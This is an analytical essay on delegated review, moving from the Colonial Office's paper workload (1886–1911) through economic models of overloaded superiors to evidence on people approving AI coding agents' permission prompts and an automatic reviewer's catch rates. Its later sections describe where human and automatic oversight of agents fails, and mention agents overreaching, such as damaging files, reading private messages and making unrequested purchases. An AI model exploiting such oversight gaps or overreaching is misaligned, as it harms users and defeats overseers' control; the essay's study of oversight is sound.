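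Around December 1886 the Colonial Office described its staff and workload for a royal commission on the civil service. It had received 12,776 dispatches and letters in 1871 and expected about 23,500 in 1886. Outgoing letters had risen from 11,068 to an estimated 20,738 over the same period. The office said its work had doubled in twenty or even fifteen years. This was a slight exaggeration, since incoming and outgoing correspondence together had grown by 86 per cent in fifteen years and 93 per cent in twenty.

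Most of this growth came between 1876 and 1881. The office attributed the extra work to the spread of British territory and influence, from the Pacific to the Malay Peninsula. The self-governing colonies now needed London less for ordinary administration, but they raised more delicate questions about foreign relations. In 1878 the office also took over part of the Emigration Commissioners' existing work.

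Parliament voted £100 for the office's telegrams in 1866–67 and £4,000 in 1886–87, about a tenth of the office's budget. Clerks had to encipher many of the telegrams and decipher many of the replies, which the Colonial Office counted as a considerable addition to its confidential work. Somebody also had to be there at night to receive messages. Some telegrams probably added to the letters too. Until 1893 the registry numbered "recorders of telegrams", which seem to have been written copies sent on by post, so a single message could be counted twice.

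The telegraph cannot explain much of the rise in correspondence. The Colonial Office's comparative table shows that the money voted for telegrams rose eightfold between 1866–67 and 1870–71, while incoming letters rose by only about 4 per cent. In the late 1870s the telegram vote rose by three quarters and letters by nearly half, but the office was also taking on new territories then. Telegrams mainly added urgent work at awkward hours. They presumably also changed what governors wrote about, since a governor with a cable connection could ask before he acted.

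By 1886 the upper clerks could "dispose at once of minor business", though only to a limited extent. On everything else they suggested what to do, or arranged the facts so that a superior could decide. Stephen had limited most of his clerks to copying, but their successors entered through open competitive examinations, which made it easier to trust them with decisions.

### Fifty-three thousand papers

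In March 1903 two senior officials wrote confidential memoranda on how the Colonial Office worked. The Treasury had asked informally whether the office needed both principal clerks, who ran the departments, and assistant under-secretaries, who supervised them. Frederick Graham, himself an assistant under-secretary, defended both grades in *Memorandum on the Colonial Office establishment* (1903). The permanent under-secretary, Sir Montagu Ommanney, wrote the other memorandum.

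Graham opened with an admission that for seven years it had been impossible to do the office's work "promptly and thoroughly". In 1896 the work had fallen into arrears, and the office had never caught up. The Colonial Office (1903) printed these annual totals with his memorandum:

| Year | Papers registered (received) | Papers indexed (sent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 14,001 | 12,912 |
| 1878 | 16,912 | 15,254 |
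| 1881 | 22,683 | 19,895 |
| 1887 | 26,240 | 22,313 |
| 1892 | 25,055 | 22,114 |
| 1894 | 22,825 | 21,830 |
| 1896 | 26,827 | 25,084 |
| 1897 | 27,970 | 27,740 |
| 1898 | 29,512 | 29,934 |
| 1899 | 36,290 | 35,449 |
| 1900 | 42,620 | 44,927 |
| 1901 | 45,928 | 51,895 |
| 1902 | 53,250 | 59,657 |

The Colonial Office's *Memorandum on the Registering and Filing of Official Papers* describes a registered paper as a single incoming communication with its own number and a sheet for minutes. The registry left out items it considered too minor for a separate record, mostly acknowledgements, petty applications and routine notices. In 1893 it stopped registering a further group of papers, about 9 per cent of the total, which accounts for the drop after 1892. Under the old rule, the 1902 figure would have been about 58,500. The work had therefore grown more than fourfold since 1873, slightly more than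 Graham's "nearly quadrupled".

The totals hardly changed between 1887 and 1892, then doubled between 1896 and 1902. The registry memorandum, written about 1920, links the start of this rise to the colonial development policy of Joseph Chamberlain, who became Secretary of State in 1895. In 1899 the office took over the Niger Protectorate from the Foreign Office, and war broke out in South Africa that October. Graham compared the departments from 1895 to 1902 in his second table and concluded that the South African and West African departments had received by far the largest part of the increase, although the others also had considerably more work.

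The staff had grown too. Between 1896–97 and 1902–03 the number of under-secretaries and upper clerks rose from 25 to 39, so although the papers doubled, the number per head rose by only about 27 per cent. That was still a real increase for people who were already in arrears. The office was also writing more for each letter it received. In 1887 it sent 85 letters for every 100 it registered, and in 1902 it sent 112, or about 102 allowing for the change of 1893.

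### Five thousand papers to a department

A normal department in the Colonial Office consisted of a principal clerk, a senior clerk and two juniors, and it covered a group of colonies. According to Graham, the office set the number of departments by estimating how much work one principal clerk could handle while still knowing about every matter that went beyond rule and routine. Its estimate was 5,000 registered papers a year. Graham admitted that counting papers was not a satisfactory measure, because some came with long enclosures such as the debates of colonial legislatures, but he said there was no other.

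In the Colonial Office copy of his memorandum, Ommanney wrote that all but one department was over the limit of 5,000 papers, and that the South African Department had more than 15,000. That department had double the usual staff, but each half still handled more than 7,500. Graham noted that an unusually large share of its papers were simple enough for juniors or the lower grade of clerks.

The office could do little to relieve a busy department by moving some of its colonies to a less busy one. Most of the West Indian colonies had to stay together because their business was so closely connected. South Africa and West Africa were each already split between two departments, and Graham thought each pair would have made seriously inconsistent decisions without an assistant under-secretary over both.

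Suppose the office worked eight hours a day, 300 days a year. A department that received 5,000 papers a year got about 17 a day, so a principal clerk could spend nearly half an hour reading each one. Seven such departments received about 117 a day, so one person reading them all would have had about four minutes for each. At the 1902 volume of about 178 a day, he would have had less than three minutes for each, and nearly 200 outgoing letters a day to check as well.

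The pressure also affected the minutes. A minute on a simple case was supposed to be full and clear enough for a lower-grade clerk to turn it into a draft almost mechanically. But Graham wrote that minutes had become "brief and sketchy", even in simple cases. Not every clerk could write a usable draft from one, and correcting a bad draft was often more trouble than rewriting it. He proposed selecting the lower-grade clerks who had shown they could draft from such minutes, paying them extra and calling them "Draftsmen".

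His proposal would have helped with the drafting, but officials also had to explain in their minutes why the department recommended a decision, so that their superiors could understand it. Graham himself valued a series of minutes on a politically important case because later ministers could see the reasons for the decision and might then not reverse it too quickly. A hurried minute was less useful for this and gave an under-secretary less reasoning to challenge.

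### Which papers did not go up

No one at the top of the office had to read 178 papers a day, because most were settled lower down. According to Graham, the senior clerk settled every paper that contained nothing controversial and nothing his superiors might find useful. The principal clerk had "absolute discretion" over the papers that reached him, and Graham assumed that he settled between 20 and 50 per cent of them. Ommanney wrote that the principal clerk passed on papers that the Secretary of State might eventually need to see, that raised important questions of principle or policy, or that would keep the assistant under-secretary informed about his departments.

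The assistant under-secretary then settled what Graham called "by far the greater portion" of the papers that reached him and sent them back to the department for action. If he had passed everything on with his comments, no Secretary of State could have coped.

These decisions were not approvals by default as long as the official had examined the paper. The office also required every paper, even a routine one, to pass through two people. Graham's reasons were that if a clerk described a letter inaccurately when acknowledging it, its writer might claim that the Secretary of State had committed himself to something, and that slips in routine papers had already led to overpayments.

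Graham gave no percentages for the senior clerks or the assistant under-secretaries, so any estimate of what reached the top needs some invented figures. Suppose senior clerks settled 30 of every 100 papers, principal clerks 35 per cent of the remainder, and assistant under-secretaries 60 per cent of what was left after that. With the volume of 1902 and an eight-hour day spent only on reading, the work would have looked like this:

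| Grade | Number of officials | Papers a day for each | Minutes for each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal clerk | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| Assistant under-secretary | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Permanent under-secretary | 1 | 32 | 15 |

Even after all this sorting, the permanent under-secretary would have had the most papers and the least time for each.

### The permanent under-secretary's strain

The office still followed a rule that all papers for the Secretary of State went through the permanent under-secretary. Graham wrote that this had caused no inconvenience when the office had a quarter of the work, but that it now imposed "an almost intolerable strain".

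The first half of that claim is doubtful. A quarter of the work of 1902 is about 13,000 papers, roughly the number that arrived each year in the late 1860s and early 1870s. Frederic Rogers, who became permanent under-secretary in 1860, continued to revise colonial laws as Stephen had done. By 1866, when the office received about 12,300 letters, this legal work and his other duties were more than he could do without help, and the office had to appoint a legal adviser.

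Graham also thought the permanent under-secretary could easily have mastered the minister's papers if he had had no other work. But the under-secretary had many other duties, some outside the ordinary business of the office, and he personally settled many papers that never went to the minister. The strain therefore came partly from the number of papers and partly from sending them all through one busy man.

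A comparison with the Treasury supports this. Graham pointed out that the Treasury had two permanent secretaries for about 20,000 papers a year, and that on the same scale the Colonial Office might claim five for its 50,000. He did not count the Treasury's assistant secretary. The Colonial Office had one permanent under-secretary and four assistants, also five in all, although legal work took up half of one assistant's time. By Graham's measure, then, the office had nearly enough senior men, but too few ways to get a paper to the minister without going through the same man every time.

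### Deciding what the minister would decide

Graham's remedy was to let the assistant under-secretaries settle more papers themselves, so that the Secretary of State would receive none "which can safely be disposed of otherwise". He had in mind papers of passing interest that did not affect the government's permanent policy, such as personal questions. It had once been understood that the parliamentary under-secretary would deal with those. The assistant under-secretaries already dealt directly with the Secretary of State on many matters that nobody had defined and that Graham thought nobody could define. He wanted them to use still wider discretion and accept more responsibility.

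Settling more papers themselves would have taken the assistant under-secretaries very little extra time, because they already had to read each paper before passing it on. If the assistants in the illustration settled 80 per cent of their papers instead of 60, the permanent under-secretary would receive 16 a day instead of 32 and would have half an hour for each. The assistants would still read 20 each, but they ought to read them more carefully, because nobody above them would catch a mistake in the papers they settled.

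The harder part was knowing which papers officials could safely handle without the minister. Graham wrote that an assistant under-secretary's "intimate knowledge" of the Secretary of State's policy allowed him to anticipate the minister's decision. The official also had to judge when his prediction might be wrong. A program that passes only some of an AI agent's actions to a person has to do both. A request that plainly broke an established policy was easy to recognise, but a case that differed only in some detail from twenty earlier ones looked safe and was therefore much more dangerous.

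Under Stephen's system, the minister received the papers and could have objected. When an assistant under-secretary settled a paper himself, the minister didn't see it and would probably learn of a misjudgment only if somebody complained. He could have reduced this risk by calling for a few settled papers each week and checking whether he agreed with the decisions.

An assistant's knowledge of what the minister wanted could also go out of date. He learned it largely by seeing the minister decide cases, so the more papers he kept back, the fewer chances he had to correct his mistakes. A new minister would have left him with much to relearn, and Chamberlain resigned in September 1903, six months after the two memoranda.

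It was also not obviously harmless to keep papers on personal questions from the minister. The office had only a passing interest in them, but a suspended official's case would have mattered more to him. They also included individual grievances, which John Stuart Mill had counted among the few things London could usefully put right after the event.

The system had some safeguards. The assistant under-secretaries conferred constantly, and each handled certain subjects for the whole office as well as his own group of colonies. Ommanney thought this kept practice consistent across departments and gave him and the Secretary of State good reason to trust the recommendations that reached them.

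### Had the office failed?

Ommanney was the one under the "almost intolerable strain", but he took a calmer view than Graham. In his *Memorandum on the organization and establishment of the Colonial Office* (1903), he concluded that the office needed better salaries but no new organisation. He agreed that the pressure had been great, because the office had spent seven years dealing with repeated crises in South and West Africa and with the federation of Australia. But he thought nobody could fairly say that it had failed to do its business.

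Ommanney and Graham were both resisting the abolition of a whole grade, which gave Ommanney good reason to say that the existing arrangement worked. Graham was also explaining why the office could not do with fewer people, and arrears helped his case. However, he thought the pressure, though severe, did not yet justify another department or another assistant under-secretary.

The two accounts are compatible if the office dealt with crises on time and let ordinary business wait. A count of unanswered papers for each department, like the one Robert Dundas ordered at the Board of Control in 1807, would show whether this happened. On present evidence, Graham's admission about delay deserves more weight than Ommanney's reassurance, because it was embarrassing for a senior official to make. The admission is weaker evidence that anybody approved things without reading them.

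### The reorganisation of 1907

The office did reorganise four years later, although mainly for a different reason. At the Colonial Conference of 1907 the self-governing colonies asked for closer contact with the office, and Lord Elgin, then Secretary of State, divided it into three departments. The Dominions Department dealt with the self-governing colonies and a few territories connected with them. The Crown Colonies Department took most of the others. The General Department handled legal and financial work and subjects common to the Crown colonies.

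The main change for the clerks was that some papers now went to subject specialists. In December 1907 the Colonial Office explained the new procedure to its staff. The Crown Colonies Department had four geographical divisions, and only the head of a division, or whoever was acting for him, could send a paper elsewhere. If he sent it to the General Department, it usually did not come back. That department settled questions about hospitals, prisons, education and sanitation for all the Crown colonies, and the office expected this to relieve the divisions considerably.

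He could also refer a paper to one of the new standing committees, which handled matters such as finance, concessions and promotions. Each committee included members from every division, so it could compare how different colonies treated the same problem. But its report went back to the head of the division, who either ordered action or sent it to the assistant under-secretary with his recommendation. The office did not expect the committees to save the divisions any work.

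The load on the assistant under-secretaries became less even. In 1903 each had supervised about two departments. Now one had the whole Crown Colonies Department, with all four divisions, while two worked on the Dominions side. Elgin acknowledged that the Crown colonies involved an immense amount of administrative work. The assistant in charge of them must have relied heavily on his division heads to choose which papers he saw.

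The permanent under-secretary remained head of the whole office and its link with the Secretary of State. Elgin made one exception, allowing the new secretary to the Imperial Conference, who was also an assistant under-secretary, to go directly to the minister whenever necessary.

In 1911 Lewis Harcourt, then Secretary of State, argued against dividing the permanent headship between two men, one for the dominions and one for the Crown colonies. *Reconstitution of the Colonial Office* (1911), the conference record, reports his argument that one of them would still have to rank above the other to control the office as a whole. If the two sides were completely separate, he said, only the political head would know the work of both, and a political head was "liable to change at any moment" and would take that knowledge with him.

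## Theories of the overloaded superior, 1971 to 1997

By 1902 the Colonial Office relied on its officials to keep most papers away from the minister. It had improvised this arrangement in response to backlogs, without any general account of what a superior gains and loses when subordinates do the reading. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, began to develop one in 1971.

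### Attention as the scarce resource

Simon's essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, begins with his neighbours' rabbits. When rabbits are plentiful, lettuce becomes scarce because they eat it. Abundant information likewise makes attention scarce, because it uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Most of the burden of a document therefore falls on its readers.

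Simon concluded from this that a new computer or office unit relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more of the information that others used to receive than it gives out. *Information and Attention* quotes a further passage in which he advises designers to ask first how much information a system will withhold from everyone else. The system can store material that others would have had to receive, or turn it into something that takes less time to read.

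A minister who spends ten minutes on each of thirty papers needs five hours. If a clerk adds a one-minute summary to each, the minister needs half an hour to read only the summaries, or five and a half hours to read the papers as well. James Stephen's written minutes likewise saved a minister time only to the extent that he relied on them without reading the enclosures.

The test measures only hours, so a clerk who destroyed every second letter would pass it. Simon also recommended a rule his father had taught him, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", because people need time to find the flaw in a fluent argument. The Lord Privy Seal broke this rule whenever he signed while a clerk from the Board of Control waited.

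### Patrols and complaints

An overseer who cannot read everything has to choose what to examine. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) discusses the United States Congress, which critics accused of neglecting the federal agencies it was supposed to supervise. The paper distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). With fire alarms, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agency, and it acts when they complain.

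McCubbins and Schwartz argued that waiting for complaints can be rational. A patrol spends much of its time on acts that harm nobody and still misses some harmful ones. Complainants find the harmful acts and bear much of the cost. Congress's instructions are often so vague that nobody can tell whether an agency has broken them until someone objects. Legislators also get credit for putting right their supporters' grievances.

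The reviewer in the earlier example can examine 40 of 100 decisions and finds 2 of the 5 harmful ones on average when she chooses at random. If the victims of 4 complain, and another 10 people complain without good cause, she finds 4 by reading just those 14 cases. But if only one victim and the same 10 people can reach her, she finds 1 by relying on complaints and would do better to sample. Even then, she finds 2.3 on average if she reads the 11 complaints first and spends her remaining time sampling the other decisions.

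Complaints fail when victims do not know who harmed them, lack the means to object, or fear the official they would accuse. They also fail when they have to pass through that official, as colonists' complaints about a governor usually did. A lack of complaints from a colony was therefore poor evidence that nobody had a grievance. A random sample also misses grievances, but it misses everyone's equally often. Complaints also usually come after the harm, so they are of little use when the overseer cannot undo it.

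*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a continuing disagreement about delegation. Some scholars assume that expert bureaucrats will systematically mislead legislators, so delegation amounts to abdication. Others assume that oversight is enough to deal with the problem. A subordinate's conduct may depend on how closely he expects his superior to check his work.

### Formal and real authority

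Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It models a superior who has formal authority over a subordinate who looks for a project to propose. At first all the possible projects look alike, and at least one is so bad for each party that neither would choose blindly.

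The superior spends time and effort G(E) to learn the value of every project with probability E. Otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate spends g(e) to learn the same things with probability e. Each further increase in either probability takes more time and effort than the last.

Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth b to him. Two numbers, α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how far their interests match. If his favourite goes ahead, she can expect αB, and if hers goes ahead, he can expect βb. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that they have the same favourite. If their favourites differ, each one's favourite is worth nothing to the other.

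An informed superior picks her own favourite, whatever he proposes. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal, since it is worth αB to her on average and doing nothing is worth zero. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Their payoffs are therefore:

superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)

subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

She should investigate until a little more knowledge is worth exactly what it costs. Being informed gives her B, while being uninformed still gives her αeB on average, so she gains the difference. His effort matters only when she is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. Writing G′ and g′ for the cost of a small increase in each probability, the two conditions are:

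(1 − αe)B = G′(E)

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

If the superior has more work elsewhere, G′ is higher at every level of E, and she investigates less for any given e. The fall in E raises the left side of the subordinate's condition. Because she is less likely to overrule him, he has more to gain from finding a good project, and e rises. His greater effort makes her investigation less valuable, so E falls a little further. Aghion and Tirole assume that these adjustments settle at a single stable point. The fall in E and the rise in e both increase (1 − E)e, the probability that his proposal decides the matter, so he gains real authority although her formal powers are the same.

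### A good match and a bad one

Suppose each person's favourite project is worth 100, his costs are 50e², and hers are 100E², rising to 200E² when she is overloaded. His condition then becomes e = 1 − E. Hers becomes 2E = 1 − αe in normal times and 4E = 1 − αe under overload. Substituting his condition into hers gives E = (1 − α)/(2 − α) in normal times and E = (1 − α)/(4 − α) under overload.

| | Good match (α = 0.8), normal | Good match, overloaded | Bad match (α = 0.2), normal | Bad match, overloaded |
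|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns the options (E) | 17% | 6% | 44% | 21% |
| He learns the options (e) | 83% | 94% | 56% | 79% |
| His proposal decides the matter | 69% | 88% | 31% | 62% |
| She approves a project worthless to her | 14% | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of his proposals she approves | 97% | 99% | 64% | 83% |
| Her gain after the cost of her effort | 69 | 76 | 31 | 25 |

With a good match, overload leaves the superior better off, because her subordinate finds a usable project more often and she usually likes it. With a bad match, she approves a worthless project half the time. In both cases her approval rate rises and her catch rate, which in this model is E, falls.

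Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior who can choose how many subordinates to have should always take on too many. They call her overloaded if adding another subordinate would reduce her profit, assuming the subordinates' behaviour did not change. The excess is worthwhile because a superior with spare time cannot credibly promise to leave people alone. They note that she would do better to commit herself to another activity, such as playing golf, but that nobody would believe her. The argument is a weak defence of the Colonial Office's staffing, because a Secretary of State could hardly choose his number of colonies on this principle.

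Their distinction between overload and forbearance is more useful. A superior who knows enough to overrule a subordinate may still let minor decisions stand, to earn a reputation that encourages initiative. Henry Hall's "policy of trust" would be an example of forbearance if the officials had examined the decisions they left alone.

In another version of the model, the subordinate starts a project without permission, and the superior can stop it later at a cost. Suppose stopping it costs 50. If the project she prefers would have been worth 100, she stops his, but if it would have been worth only 20, she lets his continue, even though she knows it was the wrong choice. Mill told the Lords that London could set aside very few acts once they were done, and the model offers a reason that would apply even to an office with no backlog.

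A subordinate can also make it easier or harder for the superior to investigate. He can expect βb if she becomes informed and eb if she does not, so he gains by helping her only when β is greater than e. In the good match above, β is 0.8 and e is 0.83 in normal times, so even that subordinate would prefer not to help.

### When she cannot tell how well they match

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that each person learns everything or nothing, that a subordinate who knows nothing admits it, and that he earns a fixed wage, though Aghion and Tirole also work out a version with bonuses. It also assumes that both people know α and β, and that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, better for the superior than doing nothing.

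A superior who cannot tell how closely her interests match her subordinate's cannot rely on either of these last two assumptions. Suppose α is 0.2 but she believes it is 0.8. In normal times she investigates as she would for a good match, and her chance of approving a worthless project is 56 per cent instead of 25. Her gain falls only from 31 to 28, because she loses nothing on a worthless project. If she lost 100 on one, an unread approval would gain her 60 on average when α is 0.8 and lose her 60 when α is 0.2. If α is below 0.5, she should then reject everything she has no time to examine, so without some idea of α she cannot tell whether to approve or reject her unread papers.

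The superior could estimate α from the cases she examines, but she examines fewer when she is overloaded. She learns nothing from the papers she approves unread unless somebody complains.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to managers who approve an AI system's proposals, arguing that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep formal sign-off. This seems right about the loss of control, but the compensating gain may be missing, because an AI agent has no obvious reason to search harder when its user stops reading. In the good match, overload helped only because the subordinate worked harder when he expected less interference. Had his effort stayed at 83 per cent, the superior's gain would have fallen from 69 to 68 instead of rising to 76.

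### Whether to check an AI's work

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task himself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. He weighs the chance of success against his own effort. His employer may value success and failure differently but cannot control his choice. If the AI succeeds with probability a, the worker notices an AI error with probability D, and he succeeds with probability w when he does the work himself, then:

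success on a delegated task = a + (1 − a) × D × w

In their illustrative example, w is 75 per cent and a is 65 per cent. Under their formulas, a good checker of moderate speed finds it worth the effort to catch 58 per cent of the AI's errors, which raises success to 80 per cent. A worker of the same speed but a tenth of the checking ability finds checking not worth the effort. He still delegates because it saves him so much work, and success falls to 65 per cent. He has judged his own interests correctly, but his employer would have been better off without the AI.

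The worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks he delegates, so he nearly always does best by delegating all of them or none. A slight change in his ability, or the AI's, can move him from one to the other.

If the AI's success rate rises to 95 per cent, even the good checker stops checking, because only 5 tasks in 100 contain an error. Results are still better than before, so less checking does not by itself mean worse work, though almost nobody is looking for the errors that remain.

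Paying people to check an AI's work becomes more expensive as its errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this problem, drawing on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version. Suppose a reviewer takes enough extra care to catch ten more of every hundred AI errors. If the AI errs on 10 per cent of tasks, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if it errs on 1 per cent, accuracy rises by only a tenth of a point. An employer who pays only for accuracy must then offer ten times the bonus for the same care, and the necessary payment grows without limit as errors approach zero.

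Even well-motivated reviewers have limited time. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the supply of competent reviewers to shrink because AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to judge senior work. They base this forecast on theory, and they also expect practice in AI simulations to train people faster.

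## People asked to approve and check the work of AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents already work under the conditions these theories describe. An agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and somebody has to decide whether to accept each finished task. The evidence that people review too briefly is strong for permission prompts but much more mixed for finished code.

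### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company wrote that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share was 97 per cent by August. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39 per cent of those the agent presented for approval.

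Users are willing to reject plans, but they may do so simply because they prefer another approach. A plan also explains what the agent intends to do. Most permission prompts in commercial products instead show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Among 290 reports of agents harming people's files, it counts 31 in which the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

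An approval rate of 97 per cent is, by itself, little evidence of how carefully a user checks an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. One user reads them all and refuses the 10 dangerous ones, along with 290 that are harmless but unnecessary. Another user reads none of them and refuses 300 at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but the first catches all 10 dangerous requests and the second catches 0.3 on average. A user who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9 per cent.

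Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read agents' permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

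Skimming need not be dangerous if people slow down for the requests that matter. In the same survey, 76.6 per cent said they checked more carefully when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do as they say, they could click through hundreds of routine prompts and still stop one that would wipe a disk.

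### Standing permissions

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. Permission to run any Python program is nearly as broad as permission to run every shell command, since a program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

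It is unclear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent an almost free hand; otherwise, about a quarter of all users had. Either way, the practice was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

At some point, 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7 to 3 per cent between March and August. It should have risen, because standing permissions remove routine requests and leave the more doubtful ones. Agents may have been making fewer unwanted requests, or users may have been reading the prompts less carefully.

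Users switch prompts off because they interrupt too often. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examines five commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. Of the 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent run every action without asking. The reports don't show how risky this is, because there is no count of the sessions that ended well.

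A narrow standing permission can be sensible. Letting an agent run a code formatter without asking does little harm if the formatter fails, and it saves the user's attention for other requests. Choosing the rules is hard because a standing permission covers actions that nobody has seen yet, much as most colonial laws took effect before London had read them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an AI agent better if they set rules in advance. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 approved or refused every action as it came up. Another group of 35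 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people without rules. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to them. They approved 133 of the 199 requests that came back, whereas the people without rules approved 96 of 238. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like enough of a precaution, though Yan's data cannot confirm this. Some of the rule-setters also joined after the random assignment had ended.

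### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automatic reviewer, a model that judges actions in the user's place, on the same commands.

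The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automatic reviewer caught 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the other outcomes follow by subtraction:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
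| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Unlike the 97 per cent, this measures scrutiny, because the experimenters knew that every planted command was dangerous. The share that testers refused is therefore their catch rate. The danger was also obvious enough that anyone who read and understood a command had good reason to refuse it. If most people slowed down for alarming requests, as they told Salerno and colleagues, far more than 143 should have refused.

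The testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the person and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the automatic reviewer alone. People caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, compared with 15 per cent of the ones it blocked. The commands it missed were probably harder for anyone to catch.

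Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains the testers' lower rate later on, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

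Fatigue within a session also explains only a few of the misses. If everyone had done as well as the testers who were shown the command early, they would have caught it about 179 times instead of 143, and still missed it 874 times. Most testers missed the command even when it came early. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command.

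Asking people to review fewer agent actions may not be enough to make them review well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a limit, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20 per cent. With a limit of 25 requests and a set of 125 difficult actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was sent the whole set, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer was sent 64 per cent of it. But Turan had no data on real reviewers, and Anthropic's testers began at 17 per cent, already below the model's floor. With reviewers like that, fewer requests would help much less, unless people also read the remaining ones more carefully.

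### How far the 13.6 per cent applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in a low figure for human reviewers. No independent team seems to have repeated the study.

The setting may also have made the testers careless. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe to damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission when an agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers protecting their own company's servers would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent, though nobody knows how much more.

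The experiment also cannot show how scrutiny varies between people, because each tester was given only one planted command. One tester in seven may read everything and catch nearly every dangerous command, or every tester may catch about one in seven. Assigning reviews to a company's most careful employees would help only in the first case. Three or four planted commands per session would have distinguished the two.

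A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since a reviewer that refused every request would score 100 per cent. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment, although in an earlier test on 10,000 actions taken by its employees' agents, the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is clearly not going to make them behave safely. But he objects that the automatic reviewer replacing them still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

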